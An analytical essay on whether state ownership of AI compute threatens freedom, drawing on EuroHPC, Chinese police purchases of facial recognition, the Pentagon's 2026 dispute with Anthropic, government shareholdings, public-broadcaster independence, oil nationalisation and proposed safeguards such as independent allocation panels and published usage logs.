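There is far less evidence of harm from the research facilities described here than from China's police systems or the NSA. Part of the reason is surely that the facilities do different work. But the public record on them consists mostly of access rules, press releases and lists of scientific projects, none of which would reveal an abuse.

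Planned audits may not reveal much either. Each gigafactory will have to send EuroHPC's board an annual audit report and data on how users spent the EU's computing time. EuroHPC could use these to find out whether start-ups got less time than they asked for, but it is less likely to be able to identify someone whose messages a model had searched, because that person is not a user.

The absence of reported abuses is reassuring about a facility that publishes its projects and admits outside researchers, but not about one that works in secret, where abuses are less likely to become public. Suppose five abuses have occurred and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. The probability that none has come to light is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If each has a 50 per cent chance, the probability falls to 3 per cent. The NSA had collected phone records for more than a decade before Snowden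 disclosed the programme.

### Freedom before the machines

These countries already differed enormously in political rights and civil liberties before they built any of these facilities, so the cases are weak evidence that public compute is safe in democracies and dangerous in autocracies. In its 2017 report, which covered 2016, two years before EuroHPC began, Freedom House gave Switzerland 96 points out of 100, Britain 95, the United States 89, the UAE 20, China 15 and Saudi Arabia 10.

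Later changes in the scores do not track state ownership of compute either. By the 2025 report, China had lost 6 points, the United States 5, Britain 3, the UAE 2 and Saudi Arabia 1, while Switzerland's score was unchanged. India lost 14, the most of the seven, although its government mainly subsidises time on private machines. Most of these facilities are too new to have affected the scores, and many other things changed over the same years.

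A better comparison would follow individual facilities over time. Researchers could record which projects each one accepted and refused, and check whether government critics lost access after an election, a change of management or a move into security work. EuroHPC would be a good place to start, because its machines share many rules but are in countries with different courts and governments.

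## State power over privately owned compute

A government that owns no AI compute can still hire companies that do, order them to cooperate, or punish them for refusing. In China, police departments responded to protests by buying facial recognition from commercial suppliers. In the United States, an AI company rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and was still in court over the consequences in November. Any assessment of public ownership therefore has to compare how a government uses its own compute with how it would otherwise have used privately owned compute.

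### Protests and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest in China led local police to buy facial-recognition AI, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the suppliers gained. They used news reports to count 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They searched nearly three million government contracts for the names of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a firm agreed to supply a police department in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

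The study compares each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. About 18 more episodes of unrest led to about 0.7 more contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

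A confounder could still explain the pattern, such as a property boom that caused disputes over land and also filled the local treasury. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by looking only at unrest predicted by the weather. A thunderstorm affects whether people in one city join a wave of protests under way elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations. This method raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate depends partly on how the algorithm randomly divides the data. The median over 100 divisions was 0.24.

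### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets did so less in prefectures that had already bought a lot of it. If A is a prefecture's past purchases, in standard deviations above the average, their main result is approximately:

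effect of protest weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

In a prefecture with average police purchases of facial recognition, the effect was 0.92. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced it by a quarter, to 0.69. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from better local government in general.

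This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it meets the usual 5 per cent threshold once the researchers control for population. They also measured only unrest that reached the news, so a city that became better at suppressing reports would look calmer than it was. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

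The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Davidson and colleagues fear a government that needs fewer people to keep control, and this is a small real example.

### What the suppliers gained

The companies benefited from these sales. A firm that won its first security contract in a prefecture with above-median recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers. Firms also became three times as likely to begin exporting, although the researchers found only 176 export deals.

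To test whether any government contract would have helped these firms as much, Beraja and colleagues compared them with firms in the same areas of unrest whose first contracts came from non-security agencies. Security contracts were associated with four to ten more products, depending on the method, and five of the six estimates were statistically significant. The difference probably arose because security agencies gave their suppliers access to large amounts of data to train their software on.

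The sales gave suppliers a commercial reason to cooperate, so the police did not need to own the firms. Of the 7,837 firms, 1,095 won at least one security contract. A police department needs only one willing supplier, and it would almost certainly find one among so many. Even if each firm independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would accept would be 99.96 per cent. With only five firms, it would be 0.5 per cent.

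Friedman's argument that a dissenter can buy paper because some seller will ignore her politics also applies to the police, who can buy software to identify her. Frontier compute has far fewer suppliers, so each supplier's refusal to sell matters more.

The study includes both state-owned and private suppliers but does not compare them. Yitu is a specialist start-up and Baidu a private internet company, but a state-owned defence group controls the camera maker Hikvision. State-owned suppliers might have been more willing to help, or cheaper. The contracts are also mostly for software and services, which police may have run on their own machines. The study is therefore good evidence that a government can buy the means of repression on the market, but weaker evidence about whether a private data centre would agree to host the work.

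### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeal court's opinion to summarise how a dispute between them began. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

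The Pentagon had threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and exclude its products. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other because they implied that Claude was both essential to national security and a danger to it. Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

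According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The last of these orders could have threatened Anthropic's access to compute. Amazon and Google, which rent machines to the company, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the ban had taken full effect, they would have had to choose between serving Anthropic and serving the US military. A government can threaten a developer's access to compute without owning any chips, as long as the chips' owners depend on government contracts.

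### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 26 March. In April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

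The final rulings also went in opposite directions, as the table shows.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute, section 3252 of Title 10 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
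| Result | Permanent injunction against the broader ban | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and she called the record it submitted to justify its actions "slim". The D.C. Circuit did not reject her reading of the first law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the second law required no bad motive, so the Pentagon only had to show that its concern was reasonable. The evidence included one occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and another when Anthropic said a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent.

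The majority's reasoning applies beyond contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the court considered Claude's training a potential constraint on operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. On that view, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks may have given the Pentagon a ground for exclusion. The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure before the exclusion, but the court treated that failure as harmless.

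Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. By late November it had not announced a decision. For now, the California injunction blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, since the government only had to win once (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

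### What Anthropic could refuse, and what it cost

Anthropic's managers could refuse because the Pentagon had no power to dismiss them. The company could also sue, publish its reasons and continue to sell to other customers. At a government-owned company, Hegseth or the president could probably have replaced the managers, much as Trump replaced directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement.

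Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has awarded damages. Private investors still backed the company, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Friedman expected capitalism to protect dissenters in this way, but a newspaper or a small software company might not have survived long enough to find investors.

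The pressure continued the day after the listing, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares, which had closed at $97.17, were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened that morning. They might have fallen anyway, because prices often swing after a listing, but an official can threaten a company's value without holding any of its shares.

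The refusal also gave the public only limited protection. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites. Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said that it had kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Private ownership thus let one company keep its own models out of certain uses, but it could not stop the government from looking for another supplier.

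The Pentagon's defenders think that even this gives a private company too much power. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for an institute close to Trump, argues that the California court overlooked the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander relying on a model needs to know it will work. This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, but it does not justify barring other companies from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. That would have punished Anthropic without making any military system more reliable.

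Courts mattered as much as ownership. Without the injunction, Anthropic's cloud providers might have had to drop it, and its legal right to refuse would have protected it little. Chinese companies have no comparable protection. Beraja and colleagues write that even the country's most successful entrepreneurs are vulnerable, and that the authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party. Private telecom companies in Africa gave in to shutdown orders under similar conditions. Private ownership seems to restrain a government mainly where the owner can challenge an order and survive retaliation.

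### Government shares in private companies

The US government has begun to acquire stakes in private companies. It holds stakes in 41, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The companies include magnet makers, mining firms and two chipmakers, Intel and GlobalFoundries. The government had committed about $10 billion in total, according to a February 2026 estimate. Intel accounts for up to $8.9 billion of that, so most of the other stakes are small.

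None of the companies that CBS News names is a large supplier of AI compute, but Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that American officials were considering a stake in AI. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund with a 50 per cent stake in AI companies. CBS News also cites a report that Trump has raised the idea of investing in Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips in the largest clusters.

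How much control these holdings would give depends on their votes. Suppose the government holds a fraction s of a company's votes and all the other shareholders who take part vote against it. If they cast a fraction t of the remaining votes, the government wins when

s > t × (1 − s), or equivalently t < s ÷ (1 − s)

A government with 5 per cent of the votes could outvote the other shareholders only if they cast less than about 5 per cent of theirs, which practically never happens at a large company. With 10 per cent, it could do so only if they cast less than about 11 per cent. With 50 per cent, the government wins unless every other vote is cast against it.

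| Company | Government's share | Votes or vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10% | No board seat; the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share" | A veto over some decisions, whatever the other shareholders want |
| GlobalFoundries | About 2% | Too small to decide a vote |
| OpenAI (reported offer) | 5% | Too small to decide a vote, even if the shares carry full voting rights |
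| AI companies under Sanders's proposal | 50% | Near-complete control of ordinary votes, if the shares carry full voting rights |
| Nvidia (under discussion) | Not announced | Not announced |

The percentage of a company that the government owns can overstate or understate its control. Its golden share in U.S. Steel is a special right rather than a large investment, yet it gives the government more say over plant closures than its 10 per cent stake in Intel does. Sanders's fund would fall just short of the majority that public ownership requires, but it could normally choose the directors. If the administration had controlled such a fund in February 2026, with half of Anthropic's votes, Hegseth could have sought a more compliant board instead of fighting in court, but 5 per cent of the votes would not have been enough.

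Trump put political pressure on Intel before the government took shares in it. In August 2025 he called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Later that month he announced that Tan had agreed to give the government a 10 per cent stake. Counting shareholder votes leaves out the influence a president already has through export licences, tariffs and public attacks.

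### Objections and replies

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, objects that the government should be a neutral referee but now has an interest in some of the teams. As regulator and customer, it could help the companies it partly owns and disadvantage their competitors. The government already gains from every company's profits through taxes, but a shareholding gives it a reason to prefer one company to another, which a tax at a single rate does not. If a new rule shifted $1 billion in value from GlobalFoundries to Intel, the government's 10 per cent of Intel would gain $100 million and its 2 per cent of GlobalFoundries would lose $20 million. The government would gain $80 million overall, even though the combined value of the two companies had not changed.

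A government stake in Nvidia would make this conflict more serious. As a shareholder, the government would profit from approving exports it might otherwise block on security grounds. It could also favour Nvidia over rival chipmakers when it buys public supercomputers. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest over Huang's return. DeHaven thinks the appearance of a conflict is bad enough. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

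Supporters give economic and security reasons for the investments. The Center for Strategic & International Studies, a Washington research group, thinks they could secure supplies of chips, metals and rare earths, though it also warns of apparent cronyism and poor corporate performance. If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, a public holding in AI companies would also return part of that income to citizens, even if the companies paid little tax. A small stake without special rights could do this without giving officials much control. A 50 per cent stake would return far more money but also give the government far more power, unless the law kept the fund passive.

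How the government acquires its shares also matters. The US government took stakes in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis under a programme that Congress had authorised, but DeHaven says that the Trump administration has built its portfolio without legislation. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on several of the investments because they fear that the government's holdings could influence its decisions on permits. Their party won control of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, and DeHaven expects it to investigate the stakes in 2027.

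Legislation could also settle what happens to the restrictions on a stake after the government buys it. The government's promise to vote with Intel's board is part of an agreement with the company, so a later administration could ask Intel to waive it. Intel would then have to decide whether to refuse one of its largest shareholders, which also controls its export licences and is an important source of its subsidies.

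## How safeguards change the effect of state ownership

Safeguards are rules or institutions that limit what an owner can do, such as independent courts, expert managers, published accounts and the US government's promise to vote with Intel's board. Advocates of public compute usually propose some of these, and critics usually reply that they will fail. The advocates need evidence that state ownership does less harm where safeguards are strong. Showing that countries with strong courts are freer is not enough, because those countries might be freer whoever owned the compute.

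### How to test for a conditional effect

Suppose that F is a country's freedom, S is the extent of state ownership and G is the strength of its safeguards, all on scales from 0 to 1. A simple model is

F = a + bS + cG + dSG

Here b is the effect of full state ownership without safeguards, c is the effect of safeguards under private ownership, and d is how much safeguards change the effect of ownership. Moving from fully private to fully state ownership changes freedom by b + dG. The following results use the invented values a = 0.5, b = −0.4, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5.

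| Strength of safeguards | Freedom under private ownership | Freedom under state ownership | Effect of state ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

State ownership does harm when safeguards are below 0.8 (−b ÷ d) and helps slightly when they are above it. A researcher who studied only countries with safeguards of about 0.3 would conclude that ownership is dangerous, while one who studied only countries at 0.9 would find it harmless. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies of rich democracies and studies of the whole world.

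If d were zero, safeguards would still make every country freer, but state ownership would reduce freedom by 0.4 in every country, whatever its safeguards. Few studies estimate d, although they need it to tell whether safeguards change this effect.

Researchers often count courts and a free press both as safeguards and as part of freedom, which makes safeguards look more powerful than they are. If a fifth of the freedom score duplicates the safeguards score, the estimate of c rises from 0.30 to 0.44, and the estimates of b and d shrink by a fifth.

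### The independence of public broadcasters

Many democracies own a broadcaster, but their laws protect it to very different degrees. Hanretty used these differences to test whether legal protection works (*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, 2009). The *British Journal of Political Science* published a version of the analysis in 2010 as *Explaining the de facto independence of public service broadcasters*.

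Hanretty measured a broadcaster's independence by how often it changed its chief executive:

independence = 1 − (T + V) ÷ 2

T is one divided by chief executives' average tenure in years. V is the share of changes of government that are followed by a change of chief executive within six months. For example, if chief executives stay five years on average (T = 0.2) and three in ten changes of government are followed by a new chief executive within six months (V = 0.3), the broadcaster scores 0.75. Switzerland's broadcaster scored 0.96, the BBC 0.89, Poland's TVP 0.75 and Hungary's MTV 0.36.

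He then scored the law that governed each broadcaster from 0 to 1. Laws scored higher if they gave managers long terms, made it hard for ministers to appoint or dismiss them, and raised the broadcaster's funding automatically. Among 36 broadcasters, a score of 1 was associated with 0.41 more independence than a score of 0, after allowing for newspaper circulation (p = 0.02). Actual scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.82, which implies a difference in independence of about 0.28, a little under half the gap between Hungary and Switzerland.

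Newspaper circulation also mattered. Hanretty argues that a large market for news produces professional journalists with shared standards, so politicians have less to gain by replacing them. If he is right, part of a public broadcaster's protection comes from private newspapers.

He also predicted that a reform in Spain, which raised the law's score from 0.5 to 0.8, would lift the broadcaster's independence from 0.49 to 0.78. But by his estimate, the change in the law accounts for only about 0.12 of that rise (0.3 × 0.41). The rest comes from his assumption that the broadcaster, which had been less independent than expected given its law, would move up to the average.

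All 36 broadcasters were publicly owned, so S was always 1 and the study estimates c + d, not d alone. This is good evidence that safeguards help a state-owned broadcaster, but it can't show whether they make state ownership as safe as private ownership. Long tenure may also not mean independence, because a chief executive could keep her job by pleasing every government. Hanretty thinks this was rare, since only 12 of 266 chief executives stayed for more than twelve years. Opinion polls also fitted his ranking. In Britain, 42 per cent of respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government, while in an older Italian survey about 4 per cent thought Rai was outside politics.

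The study provides little evidence about which rules work, because laws that protected broadcasters against political appointments also tended to protect them against other pressure (the correlation was 0.91). In a closer look at six countries, Hanretty found, contrary to his expectation, that boards were least partisan where governments had the most freedom to choose them. Perhaps politicians who already respect a broadcaster's independence see less need for elaborate rules.

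### Public media and democracy in 33 countries

In *Funding Democracy*, Neff and Pickard (2021) compared 33 countries to see whether those with well-funded and well-protected public media are more democratic. They measured democracy with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which combines expert assessments with opinion surveys. Public media revenue per head had a correlation of 0.75 with the index, but GDP per head had a correlation of 0.73, so wealth could account for much of the result.

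They also recorded which of five safeguards each country had: a licence fee or similar tax, funding set for several years, a legal charter, a separation between supervisors and managers, and appointments that no single politician controls. Together these accounted for about half the variation in the index. Only multiyear funding was statistically significant by itself. *Public Media Autonomy and Accountability*, by Benson, Powers and Neff, similarly found that multiyear funding supported the autonomy of public media in 12 democracies.

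Multiyear funding makes sense as a safeguard because a broadcaster that has to ask for money every year has a reason to avoid offending the people who grant it. But only seven of the 33 countries had it: Norway, Iceland, Sweden, Denmark, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. All seven are rich and rank among the world's 14 most democratic countries on the index. The regression did not control for income, so its result may reflect other things these countries have in common.

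The result for civil liberties was weaker, as the five safeguards together did not predict the index's civil liberties score at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.079). That score also covers media freedom, which the safeguards are partly meant to secure. Botswana's broadcaster had none of the five safeguards, yet Botswana scored higher on the overall index than Italy, whose broadcaster had four.

Neff and Pickard say their comparison cannot show clear causation, and suggest that strong democracies and strong public media reinforce each other. They also left out authoritarian countries, where state broadcasters are probably most dangerous. Their study is evidence against the claim that public funding of media necessarily leads to despotism, but it doesn't estimate how safeguards change the effect of state ownership.

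### Whether institutions change the effects of oil

Research on oil comes closer to the conditional model because it compares the effects of the same resource under different institutions. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2019) estimates how oil production affected democracy. Companies prefer to drill in well-governed countries, which could bias a simple comparison, so the paper uses only the production predicted by sedimentary basins, the areas where oil can form.

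He divided countries by how strongly other institutions restrained their leaders between 1950 and 1965. Where restraints were weak, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil production (about seventyfold) lowered democracy in 2008 by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the difference between Malawi and Algeria. Where restraints were strong, the same rise lowered it by about 0.11, and the estimate was not statistically significant.

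Cassidy's results do not show that strong institutions made oil harmless, because he could not rule out that the two effects were the same. His estimate of d in the model was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Two earlier studies that he cites found a similar pattern, with oil harming democracy only in countries that were not already democratic, so the conditional effect is plausible but not established.

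Cassidy counted all oil, whoever owned it. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) provides better evidence about ownership. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when most oil-exporting developing countries took over foreign companies' assets. Until then, a handful of foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

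Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and some governments got a larger share of the profits by renegotiating contracts without taking ownership. So the harm may have come from the money, which let rulers cut taxes and buy support, rather than from state ownership. A computing cluster costs the government money. It would resemble an oilfield in this respect only if AI earned the government so much that the government no longer needed taxpayers.

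Weak institutions also make nationalisation more likely. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin) found this in data for 1960–2006, and Mahdavi (2014) found that states were most likely to set up national oil companies where the executive faced few constraints. Countries like Norway, with a large state oil company and strong institutions, are therefore rare, so estimates of what safeguards achieve rest on few cases.

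State control may also weaken the safeguards. Luong and Weinthal argue that a state's direct control of resource revenue can lead to weak regulatory and fiscal institutions (cited in Wegenast, Khanna and Schneider, 2018). A study that treats institutional strength as fixed would miss this harm.

### How Hungary and Poland dismantled safeguards

Fidesz, the party of Hungary's prime minister Viktor Orbán, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011 after about nine days of debate (Saravakos, *The Autocracy Playbook*, 2026). V-Dem's index of freedom of expression for Hungary fell from 0.95 in 2009 to 0.50 in 2023.

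Hungary's new media laws placed the public broadcasters under a council whose members parliament elected for nine years. Fidesz nominated all of them. Hanretty's index gives terms of more than six years the top score for term length, because they protect managers from the next government. Such terms protect loyalists just as well, so a government can capture a broadcaster even when the law appears to protect its independence.

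But much of the damage was to private media. The government moved state advertising to friendly outlets, and businessmen close to Fidesz bought other outlets. On a single day in November 2018, the owners of about 476 outlets donated them to one foundation. Hungarian authorities declared the merger of national strategic interest, which exempted it from competition review. Private ownership failed as a safeguard because the owners depended on the government's favour.

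Orbán lost the April 2026 election to a party that also won a two-thirds majority. The party needed that majority to change the law in dozens of policy areas, because his government had made it a requirement. Rules that are hard to repeal therefore also protect whatever a previous government has captured.

Poland's Law and Justice party took over the public television broadcaster, TVP, without a constitutional majority. Within two months of taking office in November 2015, it passed a law that ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister choose new ones. The constitutional court later rejected parts of the law, but by then parliament had given a new council, controlled by the party, the power to choose managers. International observers concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign tool for the incumbent in the 2020 presidential election.

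After a change of government in 2023, the new culture minister used the state's rights as sole shareholder to replace TVP's managers without going through the council. Some legal experts who wanted TVP reformed doubted that this was lawful. A minister with worse intentions could use the same rights to get around appointment rules and replace the managers of a state-owned data centre.

Freedom House argues that a government's capture of public media comes before wider restrictions on society. This may only be because broadcasters are the easiest institutions to take over, but a sudden change in who runs a public facility is still a useful warning.

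### Separating the owner, the regulator and the user

An interior ministry that owns a computing cluster and decides which searches are lawful can search private messages without anyone else's consent. If a different body owns the cluster and an independent authority checks the ministry's requests, both have to agree before a search can go ahead.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, recommends part of this separation in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, last revised in 2024. It advises governments to keep ownership apart from regulation, leave daily management to the company, choose directors by merit and have outside auditors check the accounts. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that a government that is also a customer of an AI company needs similar firewalls.

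The guidelines are not binding, and their main aims are efficient companies and fair competition. A state-owned cloud company could follow them closely and still accept a lawful surveillance contract.

Separation also fails if one person controls all the bodies. A president who can dismiss the cluster's directors, the regulator and the minister can direct the decisions of all three, as the dismissals at the Tennessee Valley Authority suggest. Different authorities therefore need to appoint the heads of the three bodies, and their terms should not all end at the same time.

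### Independent allocation of computing time

A panel that allocates computing time without instructions from ministers can stop a government from rewarding its friends and excluding its critics. It works best if it publishes its criteria, gives reasons for refusals and lets applicants appeal to someone outside the panel. For small requests, a facility can avoid almost all judgement by serving eligible users in the order they apply, as EuroHPC does.

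The US task force that planned the National AI Research Resource recommended in its final report of January 2023 that a non-governmental organisation run the resource from day to day, under the supervision of federal agencies. It also wanted the operator to require regular training for users and to work with an ethics advisory board on criteria for judging proposed research by its effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

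Such a review could stop a researcher from building a tool to identify protesters, but it could also become a pretext for rejecting unpopular work. An official who dislikes research on police misconduct, for example, might object that it uses officers' personal data. The board would only advise, and it would review only projects that come through the research programme.

Every allocation panel has the same weakness. If a government reserves part of a machine for its own use, the panel may never learn what runs there. A stronger rule would send government requests through the same queue as all others, with a judge or a specialist with security clearance reviewing any that must stay secret.

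A panel can also lose its independence through its budget. Multiyear funding would make it harder for ministers to punish unwelcome decisions, but also harder for legislators to cut off money quickly if the facility began to abuse its power.

### Bans on surveillance

A statute can forbid particular uses of computers regardless of who owns them. For example, it could ban the automated analysis of private messages without a warrant for each person. An interior ministry could then no longer argue that such a search is just another lawful workload. Separate ownership and an independent panel cannot rule out that argument.

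Bans often fail because of how governments interpret them. A secret court approved the NSA's bulk collection of phone records by accepting the government's reading of a law that allowed it to obtain "relevant" records. The public learned of that reading only after Snowden's disclosures. A ban on certain uses of compute would therefore need to require the government to publish any legal interpretation that permits large-scale analysis.

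People also need a way to enforce the ban. A few months before Snowden's disclosures, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. They lacked proof because the surveillance was secret. A statute could avoid this problem by letting an independent privacy authority sue on the public's behalf.

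### Private workloads and public logs

Some chips can hide data from a cluster's owner by keeping it encrypted during processing and holding the keys themselves. Before sending any data, a customer can request a signed report from the chip that identifies the software it is running, and check that nobody has altered that software. A newspaper could then analyse leaked documents on a state-owned machine without letting the operator read them.

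Encryption protects customers least against the data centre's owner. In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to defeat it on Intel and AMD processors, but they needed physical access to the machine, which the owner has. Even with encryption, the operator can still meter customers and disconnect them.

Published logs can make it harder for a government to hide what it runs on public compute. A facility could list every project, who approved it and how many chip-hours it used. Auditors could then subtract the chip-hours for listed projects, maintenance and idle time from the total available to check for unexplained use.

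This would probably catch a secret attempt to train a large model, but it would be much less likely to catch surveillance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 50 million people each send 40 messages a day, and each message takes 100 tokens to process, including instructions to the model. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to read each token, so reading all 2 × 10¹¹ tokens takes 4 × 10²¹ operations. At 40 per cent of its advertised speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The work therefore takes 10⁷ chip-seconds, or about 116 chips running all day.

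In a facility with 10,000 chips, 116 chips are just over 1 per cent of the total, and an operator could easily record their use as testing. A ministry could also avoid the facility by buying 116 chips for a few million dollars. Safeguards on a large cluster therefore protect people mainly against abuses that need one, such as training a new surveillance model or analysing video from a whole country. To protect text messages, the law has to control access to the data.

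Protecting users' privacy can also conflict with keeping government use open to scrutiny, because the chips that hide a newspaper's documents from the operator can hide what the police run from an auditor. A facility could resolve this by giving private users strong encryption while requiring public agencies to let a cleared auditor inspect their software and data.

### Several owners or jurisdictions

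When several governments own compute, users refused by one can ask another. But someone seeking compute for surveillance also needs only one government to agree, unless the owners must decide together. Suppose that five governments would each independently refuse an abusive request 80 per cent of the time. If each owns its own machine, the chance that at least one accepts is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If they own one machine jointly and all must consent, the chance that the request is accepted falls to 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵).

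Joint consent would also obstruct ordinary users. If five governments each independently approved 90 per cent of legitimate projects, all five would approve only 59 per cent. A shared facility could therefore let an expert panel approve ordinary research but require every owner's consent for police and intelligence work. This safeguard would fail if each government could use its own share of the time as it liked, or if the host country could send police to take over the building.

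### Public funds without votes

A government that mainly wants citizens to share in AI profits does not need to control any computers. Kalash proposes that a separate public fund, not a ministry, hold small stakes in AI companies, with capped or suspended voting rights. The fund would either have no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial duty. This would stop officials from using shareholder votes to influence what a company's models output or whom it serves.

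It would not remove the conflict of interest that comes with any stake, so Kalash also wants rules against special treatment in antitrust, procurement and insolvency. Because the fund buys shares rather than computing time, researchers and start-ups get no new access unless the company agrees to provide some.

### When a government can repeal the rules

Critics object that a government willing to abuse public compute will also be willing to repeal the rules that prevent it. The invented case at the start shows how serious this is. With full safeguards, state ownership adds 0.1 to freedom, and without any it subtracts 0.4. If a later government removes all the safeguards with probability r, the expected effect is

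0.1 × (1 − r) − 0.4 × r = 0.1 − 0.5r

This is positive only if r is below 20 per cent. A country should therefore consider how likely safeguards are to last, as well as how strong they are when it buys the cluster.

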